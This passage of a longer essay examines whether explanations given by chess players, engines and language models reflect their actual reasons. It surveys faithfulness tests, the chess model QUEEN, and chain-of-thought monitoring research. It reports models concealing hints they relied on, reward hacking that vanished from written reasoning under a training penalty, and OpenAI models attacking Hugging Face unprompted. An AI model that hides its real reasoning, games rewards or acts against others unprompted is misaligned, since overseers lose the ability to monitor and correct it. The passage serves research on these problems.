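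### What fifteen titled players preferred

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, mostly FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced by BinProp and one by simply asking the model. The players chose the explanation that better explained why a position was good for White or Black, without knowing which was which.

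| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% | 68.4% |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% | 77.5% |

The preference for BinProp grows as agreement rises, but the figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 48.5 to 70.9 per cent for all questions and 48.4 to 94.7 per cent for the unanimous ones, so both include an even split. The evidence that players preferred higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger, because the intervals for the two groups with more agreement exclude an even split.

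When two masters judged the same question, they chose the same explanation 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. If the split of opinion were the same on every question, 63 per cent agreement would mean that about three in four masters chose the same explanation. Even someone who always knew the majority view would then correctly predict an individual master's choice only about 75 per cent of the time.

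## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its actual ones

The titled players in Press and Golubev's study judged which of two explanations better accounted for a position. They could not judge whether either explanation reported how a program had chosen its move. A language model can supply both a move and the reasons for it, so we can ask, as we would of a player, whether those were the actual reasons.

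An explanation is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, faithful if it accurately reports what led to the choice, and correct if what it says about the position is true. Clara played Nf7+ because she thought it was checkmate, but she said later that she played it because it wins the queen. Her explanation is plausible and correct about the chess, but not faithful. If she had said "I thought it was mate", her explanation would have been faithful but wrong about the chess.

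Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, focused on whether explanations of language-processing programs are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the program reached its output. They urged researchers to evaluate this separately from how convincing an explanation looks, and not to measure it by people's ratings. They also thought it unrealistic to sort explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Chess players' explanations would need to be judged the same way, since a player who mentions two of the four considerations behind a move has told part of the truth.

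### Guessing the move from its explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether a chess move can be identified from its explanation after any moves named in the text were deleted. The test used 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess, each with a known solution. A language model chose a move and explained it briefly, as a calculation, or as if teaching. A program then deleted the moves from the explanation, and a second model, the decoder, guessed the chosen move from the position and the remaining text. Parfenova calls the share of correct guesses "move recoverability". If an explanation conveys what mattered in the decision, the decoder should be able to identify the move.

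Most of the explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. When the same model acted as decoder, it recovered its chosen move in 38 to 40 per cent of cases, but the puzzle's solution in only 6 to 9 per cent. The explanations supported the chosen move, which was usually wrong. Two other decoders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, recovered the chosen move in 6 to 10 per cent of cases.

A decoder could also guess the move from the position and ignore the explanation. To check for this, Parfenova gave the two other decoders different combinations of position and text for 50 of the puzzles.

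| What the decoder received | Llama recovered the chosen move | Qwen recovered the chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Position and explanation without moves | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation without moves, squares or similar clues | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

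The decoders did well only when the text more or less stated the chosen move. With the moves deleted, the explanation improved their guesses by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The decoders often failed to return a usable move, which lowered the figures, but even among usable answers, they recovered the chosen move from an explanation without moves less than 18 per cent of the time.

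GPT-4.1-mini's own rate of nearly 40 per cent is harder to interpret because these controls used only the other two decoders. A model given the same position twice may produce the same move both times without using the explanation.

Parfenova also measured whether explanations change which moves a model prefers. A language model gives every possible continuation of a text a probability, so one can rank the legal moves by how likely the model is to write each one after "Best move". Parfenova ranked the moves this way for the 50 puzzles, using Qwen2.5-32B. Given only the position, the model placed the solution among its top three moves in 42 per cent of one set of trials. When it also received a brief explanation of some other puzzle, the figure fell to 26 per cent. With calculation-style explanations it fell from 40 to 22 per cent, and with teaching explanations from 36 to 30. The first two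 falls are too large to put down to chance. Explanations of the right puzzle, with clues to the move removed, made no reliable difference to the solution's rank.

A convincing paragraph about the wrong board can make a model choose worse moves. This is evidence that such text influences the model's choices, but not that it accurately describes the reasons for them. One model wrote the explanations and another ranked the moves, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4.1-mini reached its own choices.

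Explanations that mentioned a fitting chess motif, such as promotion, did not consistently come with better moves either. In pawn endings, the model chose the right move in 14 per cent of cases with a fitting motif and 11 per cent without one. In rook endings, the figures were 9 and 14 per cent. In pawn endings, decoders recovered the chosen move from 55 per cent of explanations with a fitting motif and 26 per cent of the others.

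In a smaller experiment, Parfenova moved one king or pawn in each of 25 puzzles, and the model Mistral-7B changed its move in 96 per cent of the altered positions. This resembles the test that separated Anna from Ben and Clara, except that the tester there moved the piece on which the stated reason depended, while Parfenova's changes were unrelated to the reasons given. A model picking moves almost at random would also have changed its move nearly every time.

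The models tested were very weak at chess, so they may have had no stable reasons to report. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the six in the main comparison, gave a legal move only 51 per cent of the time and found the solution 8 per cent of the time. The models of late 2026 are far stronger. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest, avoid a mistake on the first move in more than 80 per cent of tactical puzzles. The results from the six models are therefore a poor guide to what a stronger one would do.

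Testing a stronger model wouldn't remove the other limitation, which Parfenova acknowledges. The recoverability test compares a text with a move, without examining the computation that produced either. A decoder could easily get from "it wins the queen" to Nf7+ whether or not that was the player's actual reason, as it was for Anna but not for Clara. And if an expert says of a fast move that "it looked right", that may be true, but it wouldn't help the decoder identify the move.

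### A model of grandmaster strength that explains its moves

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model whose moves are worth explaining. It is small by current standards, with about four billion parameters, and plays fast online chess about as well as a typical grandmaster.

QUEEN joins a version of Leela's chess network to SmolLM3, a general language model with almost no knowledge of chess. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted connecting layers throughout most of the language model, so it can draw on Leela's internal numbers for any square as it writes each word. Leela's early layers feed the language model's early layers, and Leela's later layers feed the later ones.

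At first the researchers trained only these connections and some new symbols for the squares and pieces. They added the symbols partly because a general language model associates words like "bishop" with things other than chess. For training, they used questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about which pieces stood where, the next were about what those pieces could capture or attack, and later ones covered the same things after a sequence of up to eight moves. By the end, the model answered at least 96 per cent correctly in each category.

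QUEEN then learned the form of an explanation from about 8,600 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each contained some prose, a best move, the line expected to follow, three promising moves and an evaluation. At this stage, QUEEN's first move in tactical puzzles avoided a mistake 74 per cent of the time. A version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's numbers did so 10 per cent of the time, so the chess knowledge came from Leela.

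To improve the explanations, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the following procedure seven times:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model writes a separate explanation of the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that later position. It thus looks for a place where the model goes wrong but would judge correctly one move further on.
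4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the starting position. The merged text says why one move is best and what is wrong with the others, and Qwen's instructions forbid it to add anything new.
5. If Stockfish finds that the merged explanation has a better line than the original one, it joins the training data for the next version of the model.

Like a chess engine, the procedure passes scores back from the end of a tree to the current position, but it also passes back explanations. In training, the model then learns to write the merged explanation directly, without visiting the three later positions. The next version builds on this ability and can look one move further ahead.

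The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, although it dropped by about 100 points in the fifth. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, which comes from fast games on Lichess. Each model played only 32 games, so an error of 100 points either way would not be surprising.

| Model | Rating | Tactical puzzles with no mistake in the line | Choice of variations (1–5) | Use of chess concepts (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
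|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |

Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations on accuracy, substantiation and coherence. Accuracy is the quality of the recommended moves, which the rating estimates. Substantiation is the quality of the line supporting the move, which they checked with Stockfish. Coherence covers the last three columns, for which GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose. Sol graded its own explanations as well as the others', and gave its own the highest scores for concepts and fluency.

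QUEEN leads on the first two measures but scored below Luna, a much weaker player, on its use of concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues think the merging can carry an invented motif from one round of training to the next. A reader may therefore get an excellent move and a sound line, along with a remark about a pin that isn't on the board.

None of the three measures tests faithfulness. QUEEN could get the same scores if it chose a move first and then wrote text to fit it. QUEEN's lines, like BinProp's motifs, are justifications that an engine has checked.

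The language model's stated reasons would not be its actual ones if it copied Leela's top move and then attached reasons to it. The researchers tested for this in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN played Leela's top move in 46.2 per cent of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1 per cent, and some other move in the rest. These results count against exact copying, but a model that copied Leela imperfectly would also often play a different move, especially where several are about equally good. Even a model that made its own choice could still rationalise it afterwards.

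The training data give some reason to think that QUEEN's stated reasons are its actual ones. When the procedure merges three explanations, the result describes a comparison that really took place, because the model had assessed all three later positions and the procedure picked the best. But the finished QUEEN writes its explanation in one go. It may make an equivalent comparison internally as it writes, or it may have learned what the results of such comparisons usually look like. The evaluation in the text is more doubtful as a self-report, because the researchers replaced the score in every merged explanation with Stockfish's, which trained QUEEN to give Stockfish's score whether or not its own computation supported it.

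Researchers could test directly whether a stated reason is the actual one by interfering with the process that produces the move. They could stop QUEEN halfway through an explanation, change a reply in the line it had written, and see whether it then recommended a different move. They could also alter Leela's numbers for the square on which the stated reason depends, as Jenner and colleagues did with h4.

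### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers have tested faithfulness more directly by asking a model an ordinary multiple-choice exam question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Removing the hint is the same test as taking a consideration away from a chess player, but the conditions are much better because the model has no memory of the first attempt and the question is otherwise identical. The test still misses cases like Eva's, in which the hint and the model's own working each lead to the same answer, because removing the hint doesn't change the answer.

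In an early test, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their explanations, they gave other reasons for choosing A and almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right gave other reasons for their choice.

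Those models predated training specifically for reasoning at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test with two models trained that way. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one answer and data in the question's file that gave the answer away. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Rewarding a model during training for exploiting hints made it use them more often but not mention them more often.

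Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Chua and Evans (2025) found three reasoning models much more faithful than similar models without the extra training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, acknowledged the hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. Chua and Evans used only hints about what some person thought the answer was, and these may be easier to mention than a stray piece of data.

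A single percentage for "faithfulness" depends heavily on which hints the researchers planted. Cornish and Rogers, also cited in *Lie to Me*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working and gives the model something to write about, whereas a helpful one fits in unnoticed. Similarly, Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts were misled only by the familiar move that had no obvious flaw.

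A model may also be on course to use a hint before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), as summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), used probes to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning did as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better than that reader. So the internal numbers contain information about the use of hints that the text doesn't make plain. As with AlphaZero's network, though, finding information in the numbers doesn't prove that the model used it.

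Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to track the divergence between a model's stated reasoning and its computation as it happens. For each word the model writes, their method translates the numbers in successive layers into words, which gives a rough running account of the computation. They then train a classifier to tell from this account whether the reasoning is faithful and where it goes wrong. The method worked on several datasets and types of model. It would suit chess well, because one could check whether a square missing from the prose keeps appearing in the account.

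### Schoolbook addition

A hint test can show that an explanation left something out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95, and found that the model described a method it hadn't used.

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. The only number of about the right size that ends in 5 is 95.

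When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method does give 95, so the explanation is a good justification of the answer. Almost any person would have given the same explanation, and the model had learned to write from text by people.

The researchers traced the paths in a simplified, more readable stand-in for the model, and checked them by suppressing parts of the real model to see how its answers changed. The stand-in isn't exact, and the method gives a satisfying picture for only some of the questions they tried. But in this case the two paths are clear enough to show that neither involves carrying a 1.

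The model's account of its addition was no better than an outsider's guess, like many of the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected, and in this case the guess was wrong. This doesn't show that everything a model writes about itself is such a guess. The model answered at once and described its method only when asked, much as a player explains moves in a post-mortem. Reasoning that comes before an answer could be different.

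### Training models to report what they weigh

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of flats, loans, holidays and other things according to randomly generated preferences, so that an outsider's guess at those preferences would be useless. For example, natural light might count strongly in a flat's favour and quiet surroundings slightly against it. The models learned only from examples of choices, which never stated the weight given to each feature.

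The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, and their answers were fairly accurate. The models could not have got these answers from common opinions about flats, because the weights were random.

Next, they trained the models on correct reports about some of their choices. The models became better at reporting the weights behind other choices, including ones that nobody had trained them to make in a particular way. Models seem able to learn something general about describing their own choices. Chess players have no comparable training, because nobody can show a player the true weights behind a decision.

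Plunkett and colleagues measured whether the models' reports matched their behaviour, and a match could arise in more than one way. A model's reports might draw on whatever produces its choices, or the training examples might have changed its choices and its descriptions of itself together, without either depending on the other. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, but it matters more if the reports might later stop matching the behaviour.

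The method also works only when a few fixed weights can describe the choice. A chess player's reasons for a sacrifice don't have fixed weights, since an exposed king matters more when the queens are still on the board.

### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

There is a simple argument that a model must sometimes use the reasoning it writes down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. For a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next step. If the model can't solve the problem without these notes, its answer must depend on them in some way.

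In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then let the model answer. If a mistake in the third step leaves the answer unchanged, the model was probably not relying on that step. They found that the degree of dependence varied widely between tasks, so any claim that a model's reasoning is faithful has to specify the task.

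The hint tests may show written reasoning at its least faithful, because a model can take an answer from a hint in one step without writing anything about it. A model planning a long piece of work is much less likely to leave its plan out of the text.

In *CoT Monitoring*, a study by OpenAI, GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a more advanced model that was being trained on programming tasks. The aim was to detect reward hacking, which means earning the training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the reasoning often described the shortcut openly. The study does not establish whether such reasoning is complete, but the reasoning clearly contains useful information.

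Investigators have relied on models' chains of thought. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

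A text can be useful in this way without being a full account. If a player thinking aloud says "I'll give up the rook and go for the king", the opponent learns a lot, even if the player never explains why the rook move came to mind.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Models may stop revealing shortcuts in their written reasoning if training penalises them for doing so. Google reported a case of this in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and a longer safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

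According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it was increasing.

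If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number left out of the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Even so, nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning at the end. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

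The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training lowered its reward when it both mentioned and took a shortcut, but it could avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The chess players whom Hartston criticised for justifying their moves instead of explaining them were under some similar pressure.

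A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't aimed at hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models, used a common penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before the training. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Presumably they had reasoned that way before, so the penalty preserved the wording while the reward changed what they did.

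OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less informative even without such accidents. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. The first, solving problems without writing out any reasoning, improved as base models got better at predicting text. The second, controlling the content of the written reasoning, increased with further reward-based training and with training on text written by other models. They call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect the trend to continue as models become more intelligent. Cheng points out that the second ability can also go unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model, but the test that revealed this didn't exist when the model came out.

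A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in words. In September 2026, Kahn reported that OpenAI's Astra passes information repeatedly through some of the same layers, a technique called recurrent depth. This saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company cares about keeping the reasoning readable, and several of its researchers said they had limited the technique for this reason. He also said that if monitoring became harder, it would be for reasons other than such design changes. The study he helped supervise two months later found that some design changes do improve a model's ability to reason without writing.

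## Whether machine explanations should follow the human model

A grandmaster can give sound reasons for a move that are not the reasons that led to it, and people mostly accept this. Perhaps they should accept it from machines too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) defend a similar view about software that helps decide who gets bail, a loan or a job. They suspect that critics overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions, and so expect too much of such software.

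In its simplest form, the argument for treating people and machines alike runs as follows:

1. The reasons that experts give are often post hoc.
2. We accept those reasons anyway.
3. Machines do not differ from experts in any way that matters here.
4. So we should accept post-hoc reasons from machines.

Zerilli and colleagues want software's decisions explained at the same level as a judge's explanation of a sentence, which names the few factors that counted most without describing any brain processes. They would still give people a legal right to an explanation, and would demand more openness when the stakes are higher, whether a person or a machine decides. They would even accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

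One recommended kind of explanation is to tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if they had done no more than 10 per cent of their driving at night. Anyone with access to the software can test this by changing the figure and running it again, much as one can move the black queen to b8 and see whether Anna still plays Nf7+. Such an explanation doesn't describe the mechanism, but it can be false about how the software decides. The simple argument would also allow reasons that make no claim about how the software decides.

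### Why people trust a grandmaster's reasons

There is strong evidence that experts rationalise, though it doesn't show that they invent most of their reasons. It is less clear that people who accept those reasons realise they may be rationalisations. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work the British Psychological Society reported in 2022, think that people worry more about unexplained algorithms than about unexplained doctors and judges because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, our tolerance of experts' reasons rests partly on a mistake and is a poor basis for a rule about machines.

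Chess players have better grounds for trusting a grandmaster. One is the grandmaster's record, but a record of good moves is better evidence that the moves are sound than that the explanations are. A player could win for years and explain every game badly. Engines have better records than any grandmaster. QUEEN, the language model that plays at grandmaster strength, still sometimes describes motifs that aren't on the board.

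Another reason to trust a grandmaster's explanation is that other people can find errors in its lines. This applies fully to machines, because a refutation works no matter who wrote the line. But a grandmaster also has an opponent who knows the position and is eager to find mistakes, while a machine's explanation gets that scrutiny only if someone arranges it.

Other players have minds like a grandmaster's, so when a grandmaster says "my king felt unsafe", they know roughly what that feeling means and which errors tend to come with it, such as trading pieces to relieve the pressure. A language model may have learned to write the same sentence from thousands of annotations, and its errors may be quite different. Players' understanding of each other is one of several safeguards people have when they accept post-hoc reasons from chess players, and only some of those safeguards exist for machines.

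### Differences that might justify a stricter standard

The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. He argues that the hidden parts of human decisions are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so the hidden parts of their decisions could lead to choices no person would make. A plausible reason written afterwards might hide that danger.

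Hill's argument doesn't depend on a prejudice in favour of humans. He says that if new kinds of people appeared as fast as new AI systems, and cared as little about the rest of us as some AI systems might, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either. He is probably too generous to existing people, whose hidden motives have caused many disasters. His argument also shows only that unfamiliar decision-makers need more checking. An opaque chess engine is harmless because it can only suggest moves, so limiting what a system can do may sometimes work better than explaining it.

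Other philosophers defend a stricter standard because engineers can inspect and change software in ways that nobody can with a brain. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high and an automatic system pushed the nose down. "The system believed the nose was too high" is a fair account in terms of reasons, but it leaves out the fact an engineer most needs, that the system relied on a single sensor. Engineers need that detail because they can't correct a flight-control system by talking to it, as a coach can correct Clara by pointing out that the king escapes to g8.

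The same philosophers point out that some software's decisions may have no reasons that people could state. A program that recognises dogs in photographs may depend on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing people have a word for. Any reason given in ordinary language would be an approximation at best. That is enough for a driver who wants cheaper insurance, but an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs something more exact.

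Giving a reason can also change what a person does later, which is not true of most explanation software. In later choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended a face they hadn't originally chosen tended to pick that face when asked again. A reason made up to explain one choice can therefore influence later ones. A player who tells an opponent "I never trade queens when I'm attacking" may remember it in the next game, and the opponent may point it out if they don't.

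When a separate program explains another program's decisions, its explanations don't influence later decisions. A reason written by a language model stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation and can affect its later answers, but a new conversation starts without it. Someone who uses a machine's stated reason to predict its next decision may therefore be assuming that the machine will be consistent when nothing ensures that it will.

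### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem. For decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment, Rudin recommends using models simple enough for people to follow directly, instead of explaining an opaque model with a second one.

Rudin's main argument is that a second model built to explain the first can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, nobody would need the first model. If it agrees with the first model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

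An explanation can match every result a machine produces and still misstate how the machine reached them. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, uses a person's age and criminal history, among other things. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes. An explanation model could therefore predict COMPAS's results fairly well using race, and produce the explanation "this person is high-risk because they are black", even if COMPAS never used race. Ben's explanation of Nf7+ likewise fits the move but misstates how he came to play it.

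Rudin also denies that simple models must be less accurate. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. They leave less room for clerical error because COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

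This remedy suits chess poorly. Stockfish's developers replaced its readable scoring formula with a stronger neural network, and even the formula explained less than it seemed to. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview in The Gradient, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that many of the old formula's initial evaluations were wrong and that the search then corrected them. The engine's strength came from millions of comparisons that nobody could read. Chess doesn't refute Rudin's claim, which is about data with a few meaningful features, such as age and past convictions.

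The argument about fidelity, however, applies only to explanations that try to reproduce all of a model's decisions. "White didn't take on b7 because the queen would get trapped" leaves out nearly everything an engine computed and may still be true. A short explanation can be faithful about the part of the computation it covers, though someone has to establish that it is.

### Rationales

Some researchers have deliberately built systems whose explanations don't report how the machine being explained works. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had one program explain another's moves in the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They defined rationalisation as explaining a machine's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They based the idea on human conversation, where people who can't fully see their own reasons come up with plausible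 ones on the spot, and listeners still learn something from them.

In a second version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues paused the game for ten seconds after every action while human players explained aloud why they had taken it. They then trained a neural network to turn a game position and an action into a similar explanation, such as a remark that the path ahead was clear. The team now called these explanations "rationales", partly because "rationalisation" suggests making excuses. They said that a rationale needn't reveal the true decision process, and that people who need a deeper explanation may also need other tools.

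The case for rationales is that they are quick and people with no technical training understand them. In the 2017 study, people found them more satisfying than a robot that only announced its action or one that printed numbers. But the later study shows that people can be satisfied with an inaccurate rationale. Ehsan and colleagues gave one version of their program only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog, which was as much as a program needed to learn the game. Another version received the whole screen and produced longer, more detailed rationales, which people preferred when the context allowed. If the playing program saw only the small window, a detailed rationale could mention a log that had played no part in its choice because the program couldn't see it.

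Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, asked whether rationales make people better at chess. Stockfish's old scoring formula had more than 100 terms, and their program picked out those that counted most for or against a move and put them into sentences. An extended version added three things the formula didn't explicitly represent: whether the move captured a piece, gave check, or led to checkmate immediately or soon afterwards.

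They recruited 68 people online who knew the rules, and removed eight who missed a day or won every game. They split the remaining 60 at random into four groups. One group practised without help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The other two also saw a rationale for the highlighted move, one group from the basic program and the other from the extended program.

All participants played nine short endgames a day for three days against Stockfish. Each position was winnable in fewer than five moves, and players had at most ten. Help was available only in the middle three games of each day, so the other six measured how well they played without it.

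| Comparison | Share of games won | Quality of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rationales against no help | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Basic rationales against highlighted moves | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Extended rationales against no help | better | better |
| Extended rationales against highlighted moves | better | no reliable difference |
| Extended against basic rationales | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

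People given the extended rationales also believed more strongly that they had improved than people given none. Das and Chernova conclude that rationales can teach, provided they represent the game fully enough. The study had about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. It also can't separate the benefit of giving a reason from the benefit of telling a beginner that mate is near.

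The sentences that seem to have helped didn't come from the engine's formula. The researchers added them because learners would find them useful, though they weren't false, and Stockfish's search does look for mate. The experiment is evidence that a good justification can teach people chess, but it doesn't support the idea that the justification has to describe how the engine actually chose the move.

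### Deciding whether to follow advice

Some philosophers go further and argue that good justifications make information about the mechanism unnecessary. Someone who receives a recommendation usually wants to know whether to follow it, and knowing how a program arrived at it may not help them decide. Researchers found that an American healthcare program used patients' expected medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. To judge the program, they still had to ask whether need was the right criterion and whether cost was a good measure of it.

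On this view, a second program could simply write the best argument for each recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, the argument must contain a false claim or a bad inference, and a competent reader has a chance of finding it. Chess players use engine lines in much this way. If a sacrifice doesn't work, any line offered as proof that it does contains a flaw.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also want machines to give reasons, but only their actual reasons. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who has the final say on job applicants but gets recommendations from a program. Herbert rejects April, a Black woman, because the program advises it. The program is biased, but Herbert has good grounds to think it isn't, and he has no explanation of its advice. They argue that he isn't morally responsible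 for discriminating against April, because he is in no position to know he is doing so.

Suppose instead that Herbert ranks April among the top three candidates and the program does not. The program may be biased, or it may have found a pattern that people with April's qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which unless he sees the reasons for its ranking, so any decision he makes without them will be arbitrary. The reasons would show him whether the rankings differ because of a fact, such as April's experience, or because of how much that fact counts. Chess players settle disagreements similarly in a post-mortem, by asking whether one of them missed a move or whether they judge the final position differently.

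An independent argument for rejecting April wouldn't help Herbert notice discrimination. A second program might give a true reason, such as another applicant's greater experience, and Herbert might agree with it, even though the first program had marked April down for her postcode. He would feel better informed but still not know about the postcode. So Baum and colleagues adopt the form of human reason-giving but reject its tendency to confabulate.

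They admit that the reasons inside a neural network may be inaccessible or too complex for people to grasp, so they suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases and whose reasons can be stated. Rudin's objection applies directly to that system, because it could match the program's recommendations but give April's experience as the reason when the program's recommendation actually depended on the postcode. Herbert would then look responsible without having the knowledge that responsibility requires.

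### Persuasive reasons for bad moves

The argument that a competent reader will find the flaw in a bad justification depends heavily on the reader. Suppose a program recommends 100 moves, 80 good and 20 bad, and gives a reason for each. A strong player who reads the reasons rejects 15 of the bad moves and mistakenly rejects eight of the good ones. Of the 77 moves the player accepts, only five, or 6.5 per cent, are bad.

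Now suppose the program writes more persuasively, or the reader is weaker, and the reader rejects only four of the bad moves and the same eight good ones. Of the 88 moves the reader accepts, 16 are bad, or 18 per cent. If the reader had accepted every move without reading the explanations, 20 per cent would have been bad. Reading them therefore helped only slightly, and the reader may now be much more confident.

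A true reason can also mislead if it is irrelevant. Sadler told The Gradient that DecodeChess, a service that puts Stockfish's analysis into words, gave him one very good insight mixed with about fifty irrelevant ones. Even if the irrelevant ones are all true, a club player may build a plan on one that a grandmaster could ignore. To find out what matters in a position, Sadler runs many engine games from it and looks for what recurs, such as a need to exchange queens. This takes a grandmaster's judgement, which most readers of explanations lack.

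### Letting an opponent object

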